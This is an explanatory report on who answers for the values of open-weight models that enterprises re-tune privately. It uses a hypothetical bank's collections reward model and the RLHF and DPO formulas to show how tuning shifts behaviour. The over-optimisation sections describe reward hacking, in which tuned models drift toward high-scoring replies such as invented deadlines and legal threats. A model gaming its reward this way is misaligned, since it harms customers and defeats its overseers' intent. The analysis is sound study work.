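# Who answers for the values of open-weight models that enterprises re-tune in private

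## Private re-tuning and the parties involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into a response. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that whoever downloads the weights can also change them. The popular label "open source" is inaccurate because developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves, Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

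An enterprise, which may be a company or a public body, can re-tune an open-weight model by training it further to change its behaviour. The released model it starts from is called the base model. One common method uses preference data, which are records showing which of two or more responses a person or a grading model judged better. The enterprise uses these records to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the base model to produce responses that score higher. This process can alter the model's values. Here "values" means the stable pattern in what a model favours when considerations conflict, such as a lender's income and a borrower's hardship, and does not imply that the model is conscious.

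An enterprise can re-tune an open-weight model on machines that no outsider sees. The original developer, which trained and released the base model, then has no part in the re-tuning, and the public has no record of it. If the re-tuned model treats people badly, it is not obvious who should answer for its values.

### Why enterprises keep the work in-house

The data that make re-tuning worthwhile, such as customer conversations, medical notes and credit files, are often confidential, and many organisations do not want to send them to an AI company. Fortune (2026) lists lower prices, greater control and more assurance that an enterprise's data will not be used to train a competing product among the attractions of open weights. Cost also leads some firms to own their hardware. *Why PNC is building its own 'AI factory'* (Place, 2026) reports that PNC, a bank in Pittsburgh, is building more of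 its own AI infrastructure to depend less on technology companies and protect itself from rising prices.

Jurisdiction gives public bodies a further reason to re-tune models in private. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind a widely used public library of models, observes that governments can fine-tune open-weight models on local data under national law and run them on domestic hardware. Computing that an organisation or state controls and keeps under its own jurisdiction is usually called sovereign infrastructure.

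Firms also re-tune models for better fit, because general models contain little information about what a firm has never published. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal type system appears in no public training data. A model that could look up the documentation passed 11 percent of the company's coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed around 60 percent, but took about two minutes per response. C3 AI went on to train its own model.

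The original developer loses oversight of a model when enterprises download it and re-tune it in private. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can screen requests, close a customer's account and tighten safeguards when it discovers a problem. Downloaded models carry no such filters and nobody can revoke access to them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The developer may know how often people downloaded the files, but not what they trained the model to do or on whom they use it. If it takes the files off its website, existing copies remain, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

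Most public argument about this loss of control concerns people who remove safeguards in order to do harm. But an enterprise that re-tunes a model in private may also shift what the model favours by training it on ordinary business judgments, even if it has no wish to remove safeguards.

### Evidence that enterprises do it

Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering reinforcement fine-tuning for open-weight models in February 2026. Its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026), listed two models at launch, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model being tuned generates several responses to a prompt, a grader chosen by the customer scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. AWS markets the service to developers without deep expertise in machine learning.

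A month later, on 17 March, the French developer Mistral AI introduced Forge, a platform on which organisations train models on their own data. Its methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward model built from people's judgments. Mistral AI lists the chip-equipment maker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson and the European Space Agency as customers, but does not say which methods each one uses. VentureBeat describes Forge's reinforcement learning as "designed to align models with internal policies, evaluation criteria, and operational objectives", which is close to saying that it changes a model's values to suit the model's owner.

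NVIDIA's *How Open Models Give Enterprises and Nations AI They Can Trust* describes a third group of cases, firms that customise the company's Nemotron models. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, trained one on its legal benchmark. Abridge is adapting Nemotron to conversations between clinicians and patients. NVIDIA has an interest in advertising such projects because it sells the hardware they run on, but *Salesforce Koa* (2026) independently reports a similar project, which used reinforcement learning to specialise a Nemotron model for customer-management software.

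These cases differ in how private they are. On Bedrock, OpenAI and Alibaba do not see the customer's data, but AWS holds it, has a contract with the customer and could suspend the service. No third company has that role when the customer runs the model in its own data centre. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that enterprises will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, which would make rented services like Bedrock more common than self-hosting. Banks may be an exception. HSBC has announced that it will run Mistral's commercial models on its internal systems, and names credit and lending processes as a future area of work. Mistral AI also quotes a customer in finance that serves 65,000 users entirely on its own infrastructure. Neither announcement mentions a reward model.

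The cases also differ in where the score comes from, and this matters more for values. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes training on human preferences from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a task checker awards the score, for example by running a program's tests or checking a sum. A reward model predicts what the people who made the comparisons would have chosen, with no such external standard, so their priorities, habits and blind spots become the target. AWS's service accepts rule-based graders (task checkers) and AI judges for subjective matters such as conversational quality. An AI judge falls between a task checker and a reward model, because it applies instructions that someone at the enterprise wrote, with whatever leanings the judging model already had.

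Much of the published enterprise work is closer to the task-checker end, since vendors like to report accuracy. But preference data also appear in it, and Lorica lists them among the ingredients that companies such as Thomson Reuters and Cursor combine after initial training on domain text. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose reward models started from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, were trained on preference data and were then used to guide reinforcement learning. It shows that the method works at that size, but not that banks or hospitals use it.

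How many enterprises train their own reward models is unknown, and no public survey or usage index appears to count them. The available figures measure neighbouring things:

- Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that 6.1 percent of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January, as Fortune reports.
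- Open-weight models accounted for 62 percent of the text passing through one gateway, Vercel's, on 22 August, by Constellation Research's account.
- Fireworks, a hosting company, told the market that more than 95 percent of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' data. A few large customers could produce most of that, and the figure covers every method of specialisation.
- A Mozilla report drew on a survey of 1,494 developers and found, as Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, relates, that enterprises still struggle to get open models into production.

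These numbers would not include a reward model that a bank runs on its own servers, because gateways and hosts count only what passes through them. Forrester, a research firm enthusiastic about custom models, still calls their release "a relative trickle across most enterprises". That seems fair for now, since most organisations still rent their models, although some re-tune privately and suppliers are making it easier.

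### A hypothetical bank

A hypothetical European bank downloads a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model under a permissive licence, which allows modification and commercial use with few conditions. It installs the model in its own data centre. The bank then gathers 100,000 comparisons from its collections staff, who contact customers behind on their payments. For each comparison, an employee reads a customer's message and picks the better of two possible replies.

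One message might come from a customer who has lost her job and cannot pay this month's instalment. The first reply proposes a smaller payment by Friday and offers to set it up immediately. The second explains that she has a right to ask for relief, such as a pause in payments, and how to do so. Staff tend to choose the first because their job is to secure payment, and a reply that does so looks good to them. The bank has no policy against mentioning relief. It trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to re-tune the downloaded model.

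The bank puts the result to two uses:

(a) It answers customers in arrears.

(b) It helps assess loan applications, although every comparison came from collections, not lending. The EU's AI Act classifies assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

The example is technically ordinary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100,000 to 500,000 pairs as the usual size of a preference dataset and $2 to $5 as the price of one human comparison. At one judgment per pair, the bank's set would cost between $200,000 and $500,000. The most ambitious corporate projects cost far more. Thomson Reuters trained a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens of legal and other text. It spent under $450,000 on computing for the final run but about $40 million on the whole two-year effort, by the estimate its technology chief gave Lorica. The bank skips the costly part by leaving the model's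 knowledge mostly unchanged and adjusting which answers it tends to give.

A real project comes fairly close to use (a). In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), of Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to negotiate repayment with debtors. They simulated negotiations and scored each one on how favourable the final agreement was to the creditor. Another language model scored the conversation from the debtor's side, for empathy, respect, transparency and communication. They ranked candidate replies by a weighted sum of the two scores and trained the model directly on the resulting pairs, without a separate reward model.

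Yang and colleagues judged that most of the existing models they tested "over-concede", agreeing to repayment plans that debtors could afford but that recovered too little money. A debt adviser might read the same transcripts and think the models behaved rather well. Whether leniency is a defect depends on how much weight is given to recovering money and how much to keeping plans affordable, and the creditor's side set those weights. Yang and colleagues studied 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors, but confidentiality agreements forbid them to publish these, so they released synthetic debtor profiles instead. The hypothetical bank publishes nothing, and the weight it gives each goal is implicit in 100,000 clicks.

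### Who controls and knows what

Five parties have some connection with the bank's model. The table sets out their positions when the bank does the work itself.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The weights as released, the documentation, the licence terms, any later version | How it trained the base model; nothing about the bank's comparisons or customers |
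| Enterprise (the bank) | The choice of base model, who judges and under what instructions, how far to tune, where to use the result | Everything from the download onwards; usually not the original training data |
| Tool vendor or host, if any | Default settings and software; a host also controls the machines | A vendor may know little beyond the sale; a host holds the data |
| People who give judgments (collections staff) | Each single choice | Why they preferred a reply; often not what the bank will do with the choice |
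| People affected (customers in arrears, loan applicants) | Whether to complain or go elsewhere | Their own case and the replies they received; probably not that any tuning took place |

In practice, the roles overlap. Mistral is both the original developer of its models and the vendor of Forge. According to *Own Your Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the launch, customers can train on their own clusters for a licence fee, and Mistral places engineers with those that need help. A developer whose engineers work in the customer's office knows far more about the re-tuning than one whose weights a stranger downloaded. Hosting arrangements also vary. In Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, the company runs the machines, but the customer writes the training procedure and so decides what the training rewards.

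A language model can also replace the people who give judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the cost of a language model's comparison at about a tenth of a person's, with 85 to 90 percent agreement between the two. If the bank used a language model this way, the judging model's leanings would enter the reward model, and the judging model's developer would become a sixth party without knowing it.

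People affected by a re-tuned model may not even be able to find out who made its base model. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, built its Fin Apex model by training an open-weight base with reinforcement learning, based on whether customers' problems were actually resolved. Its Fin service handles over two million conversations a week. VentureBeat reported that Intercom declined to name the base, citing competition and its plans to switch bases over time. Someone with a complaint about such a model could name the business they were dealing with, and possibly Intercom, but not the base model's developer.

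### Four senses of answering

Suppose the customer who lost her job never learns from the bank's model that she could ask for a pause in payments. She borrows elsewhere at a high rate to make the payment and falls further into debt. The question of who answers for this combines at least four questions.

Someone may have had a legal duty to test the model, document it, tell customers about relief, or keep a person in charge of certain decisions. These duties apply whether or not anyone is harmed, and a regulator can enforce them before a customer complains.

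A party that has to pay for the harm need not be the one that broke a duty. Contracts and insurance shift the cost from one party to another, and some laws make a producer pay for a defective product without proof of fault.

Someone may owe the borrower, or a court, an explanation of why the model did not mention relief. A full explanation would need knowledge that different parties hold. The collections staff know why they preferred one reply to another, and the bank's engineers know how those choices became a score. The original developer can describe the base model but has never seen any of the staff's comparisons.

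Someone also has to be able to correct the model. The bank can collect new comparisons, retrain, or go back to the base model it downloaded. The original developer can publish a better model, but doing so won't change the bank's copy.

A party can have some of these abilities and burdens without the others. The original developer could fully comply with a law requiring it to document its model thoroughly and still have no power over what the bank's copy says to people in arrears. The collections staff could give the most illuminating part of the explanation, but they cannot retrain the model and are unlikely to pay. The host of a rented service could at least stop the machines. The hypothetical bank has no host, so only the bank can change the model or switch it off while it is running.

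## How a private reward model changes what a model favours

The bank controls its copy of the model through many separate decisions, most of which look clerical or technical to the person making them. For each step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in order, the table lists the choice that affects the model's values, who makes it, and what record remains on the bank's machines.

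| Step | Value choice | Who makes it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the judging instructions | What "better" means when recovering money conflicts with informing the customer | Collections managers, perhaps with compliance staff | The instructions and any drafts |
| Choose prompts | Which customers and situations count | Data team | The prompt file and the rule for sampling it |
| Generate candidate replies | Which answers staff can choose between | Engineers | Both replies in each pair, the model version, the sampling settings |
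| Collect comparisons | Which reply wins, case by case | Collections staff | 100,000 choices, with names and times if the bank logs them |
| Train the reward model | Which comparisons to keep and how to pool them | Engineers | The reward model's weights and a training log |
| Tune the model | How far the scores may override the base model | Engineers | A configuration file, a training log, the tuned weights |
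| Test and deploy | What counts as passing, and for which uses | Engineers propose, a manager signs off | Test results, the approval, later conversation logs |

### Instructions, prompts and comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes long, intricate judging instructions, full of corner cases and priorities, that companies agree with the vendors who supply their judges. The bank uses its own staff as judges, and its instructions might fit on one page: choose the more useful reply, prefer polite ones, and reject any that promise what the bank cannot deliver. If they don't mention relief, each employee has to decide whether explaining it is more useful than arranging a payment, and useful to whom. Longer instructions would help, but only up to a point. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional judges follow their instructions or their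 own values.

The data team could take its prompts from past chats, and AWS lets its customers train on stored logs of earlier use. But logs over-represent customers who write often and miss those who gave up, and the bank's collections logs contain no loan applicants. Public preference data are also skewed. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that requests for information make up 37 to 51 percent of each of four widely used datasets, while planning, brainstorming, role play and editing make up only 2 to 6 percent each.

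The candidate replies limit which preferences staff can express. Lambert points out that a chosen reply need not be good, only better than the alternative. Suppose the base model, replying to the customer who lost her job, explains her right to relief 80 percent of the time and asks for immediate payment the other 20 percent. If replies were paired at random, only 32 percent of pairs would contain one of each. In another 4 percent, both replies would ask for payment, so staff could not choose relief. Engineers can arrange more contrasting pairs, but they then decide which disagreements staff get to settle.

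Staff then pick the reply they prefer. Some interfaces let them record how strongly they prefer it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but engineers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training, so a hesitant choice counts as much as a certain one. Lambert also warns of biases that judges rarely notice in themselves, such as a preference for long replies, tidy formatting, flattery or a good opening line.

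### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found. Engineers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and reply into a single number, the reward. Training then fits these numbers to the comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers reply B to reply A is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

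P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(B) − r(A)]))

Equal rewards give 50 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

The loss is small when the reward model already scored the chosen reply much higher, and large when it was confident and wrong.

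Suppose the bank's staff prefer the pay-now reply to the relief-rights reply in 75 percent of comparisons. If the two replies have equal rewards, the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the pay-now reward is higher by ln 3 (about 1.1), because that gap corresponds to the staff's odds of three to one. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 0.80, because the reward model would then give pay-now a 95 percent chance of being preferred and incur a large loss on the quarter of comparisons where staff chose the other reply.

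The gap would be ln 3 whether every employee chose pay-now three times in four, or three-quarters of the staff always chose it and the remaining quarter, perhaps people who used to work in debt advice, never did, so it can't be used to tell who disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the judgments but is not given to the reward model. They prove that standard training, given comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means a reply's average probability of beating the alternatives. With two replies, this is a majority vote, which doesn't account for how much is at stake for each side.

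The paper's example is an assistant that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they depend on. The bank's case is worse in one respect, because customers in arrears have no say in the training, even as a minority.

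Pooling also gives judges a reason to misreport. An employee who wants the model to mention relief more often does best to always choose the reply that mentions it, even when she thinks a payment plan would suit the customer better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, so that a wide range signals a dispute. On a public dataset that mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, it detected the conflict without labels showing which was which. Penalising replies with a wide range also made the reward model less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The bank could more simply store an employee code with each choice and check whether the disagreements are between employees.

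Data cleaning can remove dissent before anyone examines it. Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over five public datasets, and in four of them it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. They suggest that some recorded choices were arbitrary or concerned nearly identical replies. By filtering on this signal and on prompt quality, they built a mixture that was 30 percent smaller than the best single dataset and did better on benchmarks. That is sensible for mathematics or code, but at the bank, a filter based on the majority's reward model would treat the quarter of choices that favoured relief as errors and delete them. With no dissent left in the data, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and only the length of training or some added restraint would limit the gap.

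### Tuning the model against the scores

Left unrestrained during tuning, the language model would drift towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The usual objective therefore sets a price on leaving the base model's behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

maximise: expected reward − β × D(tuned model, base model)

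D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(tuned probability / base probability) over the tuned model's replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the tuned model favours replies that the base model rarely writes. Engineers set β (beta), the penalty per unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. For any given prompt,

tuned probability of a reply ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

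where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the total over all possible replies makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the tuned model and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two match.

For the bank, the base probabilities are 80 percent for relief-rights and 20 percent for pay-now, and the reward for pay-now is higher by ln 3. The exponential therefore multiplies the weight of pay-now by 3 to the power 1/β. When β is 1, pay-now has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 against 0.8 for relief-rights, so its probability rises from 20 percent to 0.6/1.4, or about 43 percent.

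| Beta | Multiplier on pay-now | Pay-now reply | Relief-rights reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The staff's judgments are the same in every tuned row. At a beta of 1, the customer who lost her job will probably still learn about relief, but at 0.1 only about one such customer in 15,000 will. At that lower setting, even a weak preference makes the model's behaviour nearly uniform. If staff had chosen pay-now only 60 percent of the time, the tuned model would still produce it in about 94 percent of cases. Matching the staff's 75 percent would take a beta of about 0.44, and nothing in the procedure steers engineers towards that value.

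Beta is a number in a configuration file, and the engineer may accept the default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents one popular tuning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several replies to the same prompt against each other. In version 0.22.1 the default beta is zero, because recent studies, mostly of reasoning tasks, found that the penalty was not essential. At zero the formula above no longer applies. The objective then favours putting all the probability on the top-scoring reply, and the size and number of training steps limit how far the model moves. The software logs the divergence only when beta is nonzero, so a bank that keeps the default loses the most direct running record of how far its model has moved.

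The effect of beta depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. An example recipe for reasoning in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses a beta of 0.001, but that figure can't be used directly in the bank's calculation, because GRPO by default rescales the rewards within each group of replies. Christian and colleagues write the formula with beta inverted, so that a higher value means stronger tuning. Someone who found only "beta 0.1" in the bank's files therefore couldn't tell what the bank did.

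The percentages in the table describe the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. A real prompt has too many possible replies to add up, so the algorithm works from samples and runs until the engineers decide to stop it. The reward gap also varies between prompts, because the reward model extrapolates from comparisons on other prompts. The bank can expect the direction of the change and its sensitivity to beta to hold, but not the exact figures.

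### When scores part from what the judges wanted

The staff's choices favoured replies that left out relief information, and the model takes that preference further than they did. Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the scores keep rising while the model produces replies the judges would dislike.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary and each appear 49 percent of the time. The third appears 2 percent of the time and is the least acceptable, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. The reward looks sound on everyday data because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. Strong tuning on this reward then shifts probability onto the third output.

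At the bank, the rare reply might contain an invented deadline and a threat of legal action at midnight. If the staff saw hardly any replies like it, the reward model may have learned only to score urgent replies higher, even though no employee ever preferred an invented deadline. Suppose the base model writes such a reply 2 percent of the time and the reward model scores it one point above all the others. Its share would rise to about 5 percent at a beta of 1 and to 99.8 percent at a beta of 0.1.

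Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the general pattern in 2023, using a stronger reward model to stand in for the truth. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relates, tuning against a weaker reward model kept raising the weaker model's scores, while the stronger model's scores rose, peaked and then fell. For the simple method of drawing n replies and keeping the top-scoring one, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their curve in this form:

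true reward = starting value + a√D − bD

Here D grows with the logarithm of n, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the size of the reward model. The square-root term dominates at first, so early optimisation helps. The benefit peaks when √D equals a/(2b), after which more optimisation does harm.

This curve comes from reward errors that favour a particular behaviour, such as length, confidence or, at the bank, urgency. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrated every reply by the same amount would still rank them all correctly. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons of the tuned model's own replies slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

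### Testing and approval

A high reward is therefore weak evidence that the tuned model is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing with human judgments kept out of training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks of whether the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that engineers should read the replies with extreme rewards, where an invented deadline would probably show up. The bank could also run a check using only the data it already has. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and tuned a model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

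None of this would necessarily reveal the missing relief information. If collections staff also judge the test, a model that almost always asks for payment will do well, because the staff prefer its reply to the relief-rights reply three times in four. Splitting the data does not help either, since both halves contain the same preference. Anyone who counted how often the replies mention relief would notice the omission. A debt adviser on the test panel would notice it too, so whoever picks the judges decides whose objections can delay deployment.

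Engineers also choose which version to submit for approval. AWS gives customers access to checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, so they can pick the best performer. An earlier checkpoint is usually closer to the base model, and picking one can have much the same effect as raising beta. The bank's approval has to cover lending as well as collections, and the manager who signs it would learn very little about loan applications from a test set made of collections chats.

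### Tuning without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model from the process. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that if rewards determine the ideal tuned probabilities, those probabilities also reveal the rewards:

reward = β × ln(tuned probability / base probability) + a term shared by all replies to the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the shared term cancels. Substituting the remaining terms into the loss gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Training raises the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, with each probability measured relative to the base model's. In the ideal case, the bank would get the same percentages as in the table above, because it would be using the same judgments and the same beta.

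In practice, DPO and RLHF can produce different results. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that their equivalence depends on an implicit assumption. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed file of pairs, whereas a reward model can score new replies as the language model changes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that DPO also over-optimises, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. DPO appeals to enterprises because it needs fewer models and less computing. Yang and colleagues' debt-negotiation model also learned directly from pairs. The value choices remain in the instructions, the pairs and beta, but the bank would have no separate scoring model for anyone to question, only the pairs and whatever rewards an expert could infer from the two language models' probabilities.

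### Rubrics and programs as judges

An AI judge can score replies instead of staff, using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In the sample output in AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, a reply scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for policy compliance and 0.85 overall. The overall score here is the average of the other two, but the format doesn't require equal weights. The customer sets the weights in its own scoring code.

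Lambert shows rubrics that mark some criteria as hard rules and others as principles, and a template that gives desirable features weights from 1 to 5 and pitfalls negative weights. The bank's rubric could include "tells a customer in hardship about relief" with a weight of 5, with a weight of 1, or not at all. A manager or a regulator could read that line in seconds, but nobody could review 100,000 clicks that quickly. The judge model still has to interpret the line, though. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy, so a judge model's misreading of "hardship" would tend to recur across the training data. Developers also often have a language model write a new rubric for each prompt, in which case the bank controls only the template it gives that model.

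A program can replace the judge where it can check the result. Hugging Face's demonstration program awards a point for each different letter in a reply, which shows that tuning will optimise for any number a program returns. The bank could check whether a reply states the customer's balance correctly, and few people would object. It could also check whether the customer paid within thirty days. That test is just as objective and leaves no room for an employee's bias. But by choosing it, the bank makes repayment the purpose of the conversation, and a customer who borrowed elsewhere at a high rate to pay her instalment would count as a success.

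## What the original model still contributes and what tuning changes by accident

Experiments suggest that the bank is not the only source of its model's values, even though its managers write the judging instructions, its staff make the choices and its engineers set beta. A reward model can contain more than the staff's judgments, and tuning can change behavior the staff never judged. It is hard to say how large these effects would be at a real bank.

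### What a reward model inherits

To measure how much of a base model's leanings a reward model keeps, Christian and colleagues tested ten open-weight reward models from a public leaderboard. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about the worst. The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled to study values. One dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns a person's own goals (success, skills, freedom), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friends).

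For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43, a moderate difference of about four-tenths of a standard deviation between the averages, with plenty of overlap. The difference is relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among the ten top-scoring words in their shared vocabulary. The Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In the other dictionary, which covers five moral themes, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher for the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The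 results for the worst thing were less clear.

The ten reward models came from several developers with different data, which might have explained the split. But the same split appears in the base models before anyone trains a reward model on them. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward, as DPO does. They scored each token, a word or part of a word, as

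score = ½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If p is 5 percent and q is 45 percent, the score is about 0.55. A token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0009 percent has the same ratio, but its score is practically zero, so junk that neither model would ever write drops out. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

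The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. The team then used these models to score every token in the vocabulary. With about 77,000 training comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. The team also trained on subsets of a second dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap shrank as the subsets grew, but it mostly closed only with close to 100,000 comparisons.

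A reward model that started from Qwen 2.5 3B leaned further towards communion than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both of the others even after 100,000 comparisons. The Llama-Gemma gap also persisted in reward models that a different team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved the base model's leanings too, so the result is weak evidence about what 630,000 comparisons would do in ordinary training.

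Christian and colleagues' results do not transfer easily to the bank, even though its 100,000 comparisons seem just enough. They used general-purpose data, whereas all the bank's comparisons concern collections. Their controlled runs used models with two or three billion parameters, and the bank's has 70 billion. They tested seven dimensions of value, mostly through one-word answers, and measured reward scores rather than the conduct of an assistant tuned on those scores. It is unclear whether a lean towards "freedom" would make a model harsher or more lenient with a debtor.

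### Two routes from the base model

The base model affects the bank's result through the reward model and also directly, because tuning starts from the base model's habits. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, offer evidence on the direct route. They tuned two small chat models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods (DPO and PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning), giving eight combinations. They presented each model with awkward social situations. For example, someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The speaker privately gives it one star out of five, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing".

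From these choices they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. Most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of training. As expected, a dataset built around instruction-following and truthfulness raised the weight on information, and one that emphasises harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But neither dataset made the two models converge, and Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout.

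The four PPO runs were a partial exception. They all used the same reward model, and all ended up at about 0.7 on one measure, how informative the speaker wants to seem. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. A shared reward model may therefore pull different base models together on some values. This was a small study of white lies, with one pass through the data, and Murthy and colleagues say only that the base model "may have an outsized impact".

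The table uses the idealised tuning formula to show when the base model's habits matter in the bank's case. It keeps the staff's three-to-one preference for the pay-now reply fixed and varies the base model's habits.

| Pay-now replies before tuning | After tuning, beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 20% (the bank's base model) | 43% | 69% | over 99.9% |
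| 50% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The bank's choice of base model affects the outcome more than most of its later decisions if tuning is light, but it stops mattering if tuning is heavy.

Leanings inherited through the reward model, by contrast, grow stronger as beta falls and tuning gets harder. Suppose the base model would write a strict and a lenient reply to a loan applicant equally often. The bank's staff made no comparisons about loans, but the reward model scores the strict reply 0.2 points higher because of a leaning it inherited. The tuned model would give the strict reply 55 percent of the time at a beta of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.1. An engineer who tunes hard to make the model reflect the bank's preferences could therefore amplify a preference that nobody at the bank holds.

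How far comparisons can override a model's earlier values also depends on what they contrast. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' stances through each stage of training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, largely set their values. Training on widely used preference datasets then changed those values very little, because the chosen and rejected replies express much the same values. Preference training did override the earlier stances when the researchers built datasets in which the two replies differed sharply in values. The bank's comparisons contrast pay-now with relief-rights, so they should strongly affect that choice. They contain little contrast on privacy, fairness between applicants or almost anything else, so the original developer's training probably still shapes the model's behavior there.

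So no fixed percentage of a tuned model's values belongs to each party. In the idealised formula, the contributions add up when expressed as log-odds. For the pay-now reply, the base model contributes −1.39, and the staff's judgments contribute +1.10 at a beta of 1 or +10.99 at a beta of 0.1. But that sum holds for only one prompt, and the staff's part may include something the reward model inherited. It is more reliable to change one ingredient and repeat the tuning, for instance with a different base model or with comparisons made by debt advisers, but only the bank has the materials to do this.

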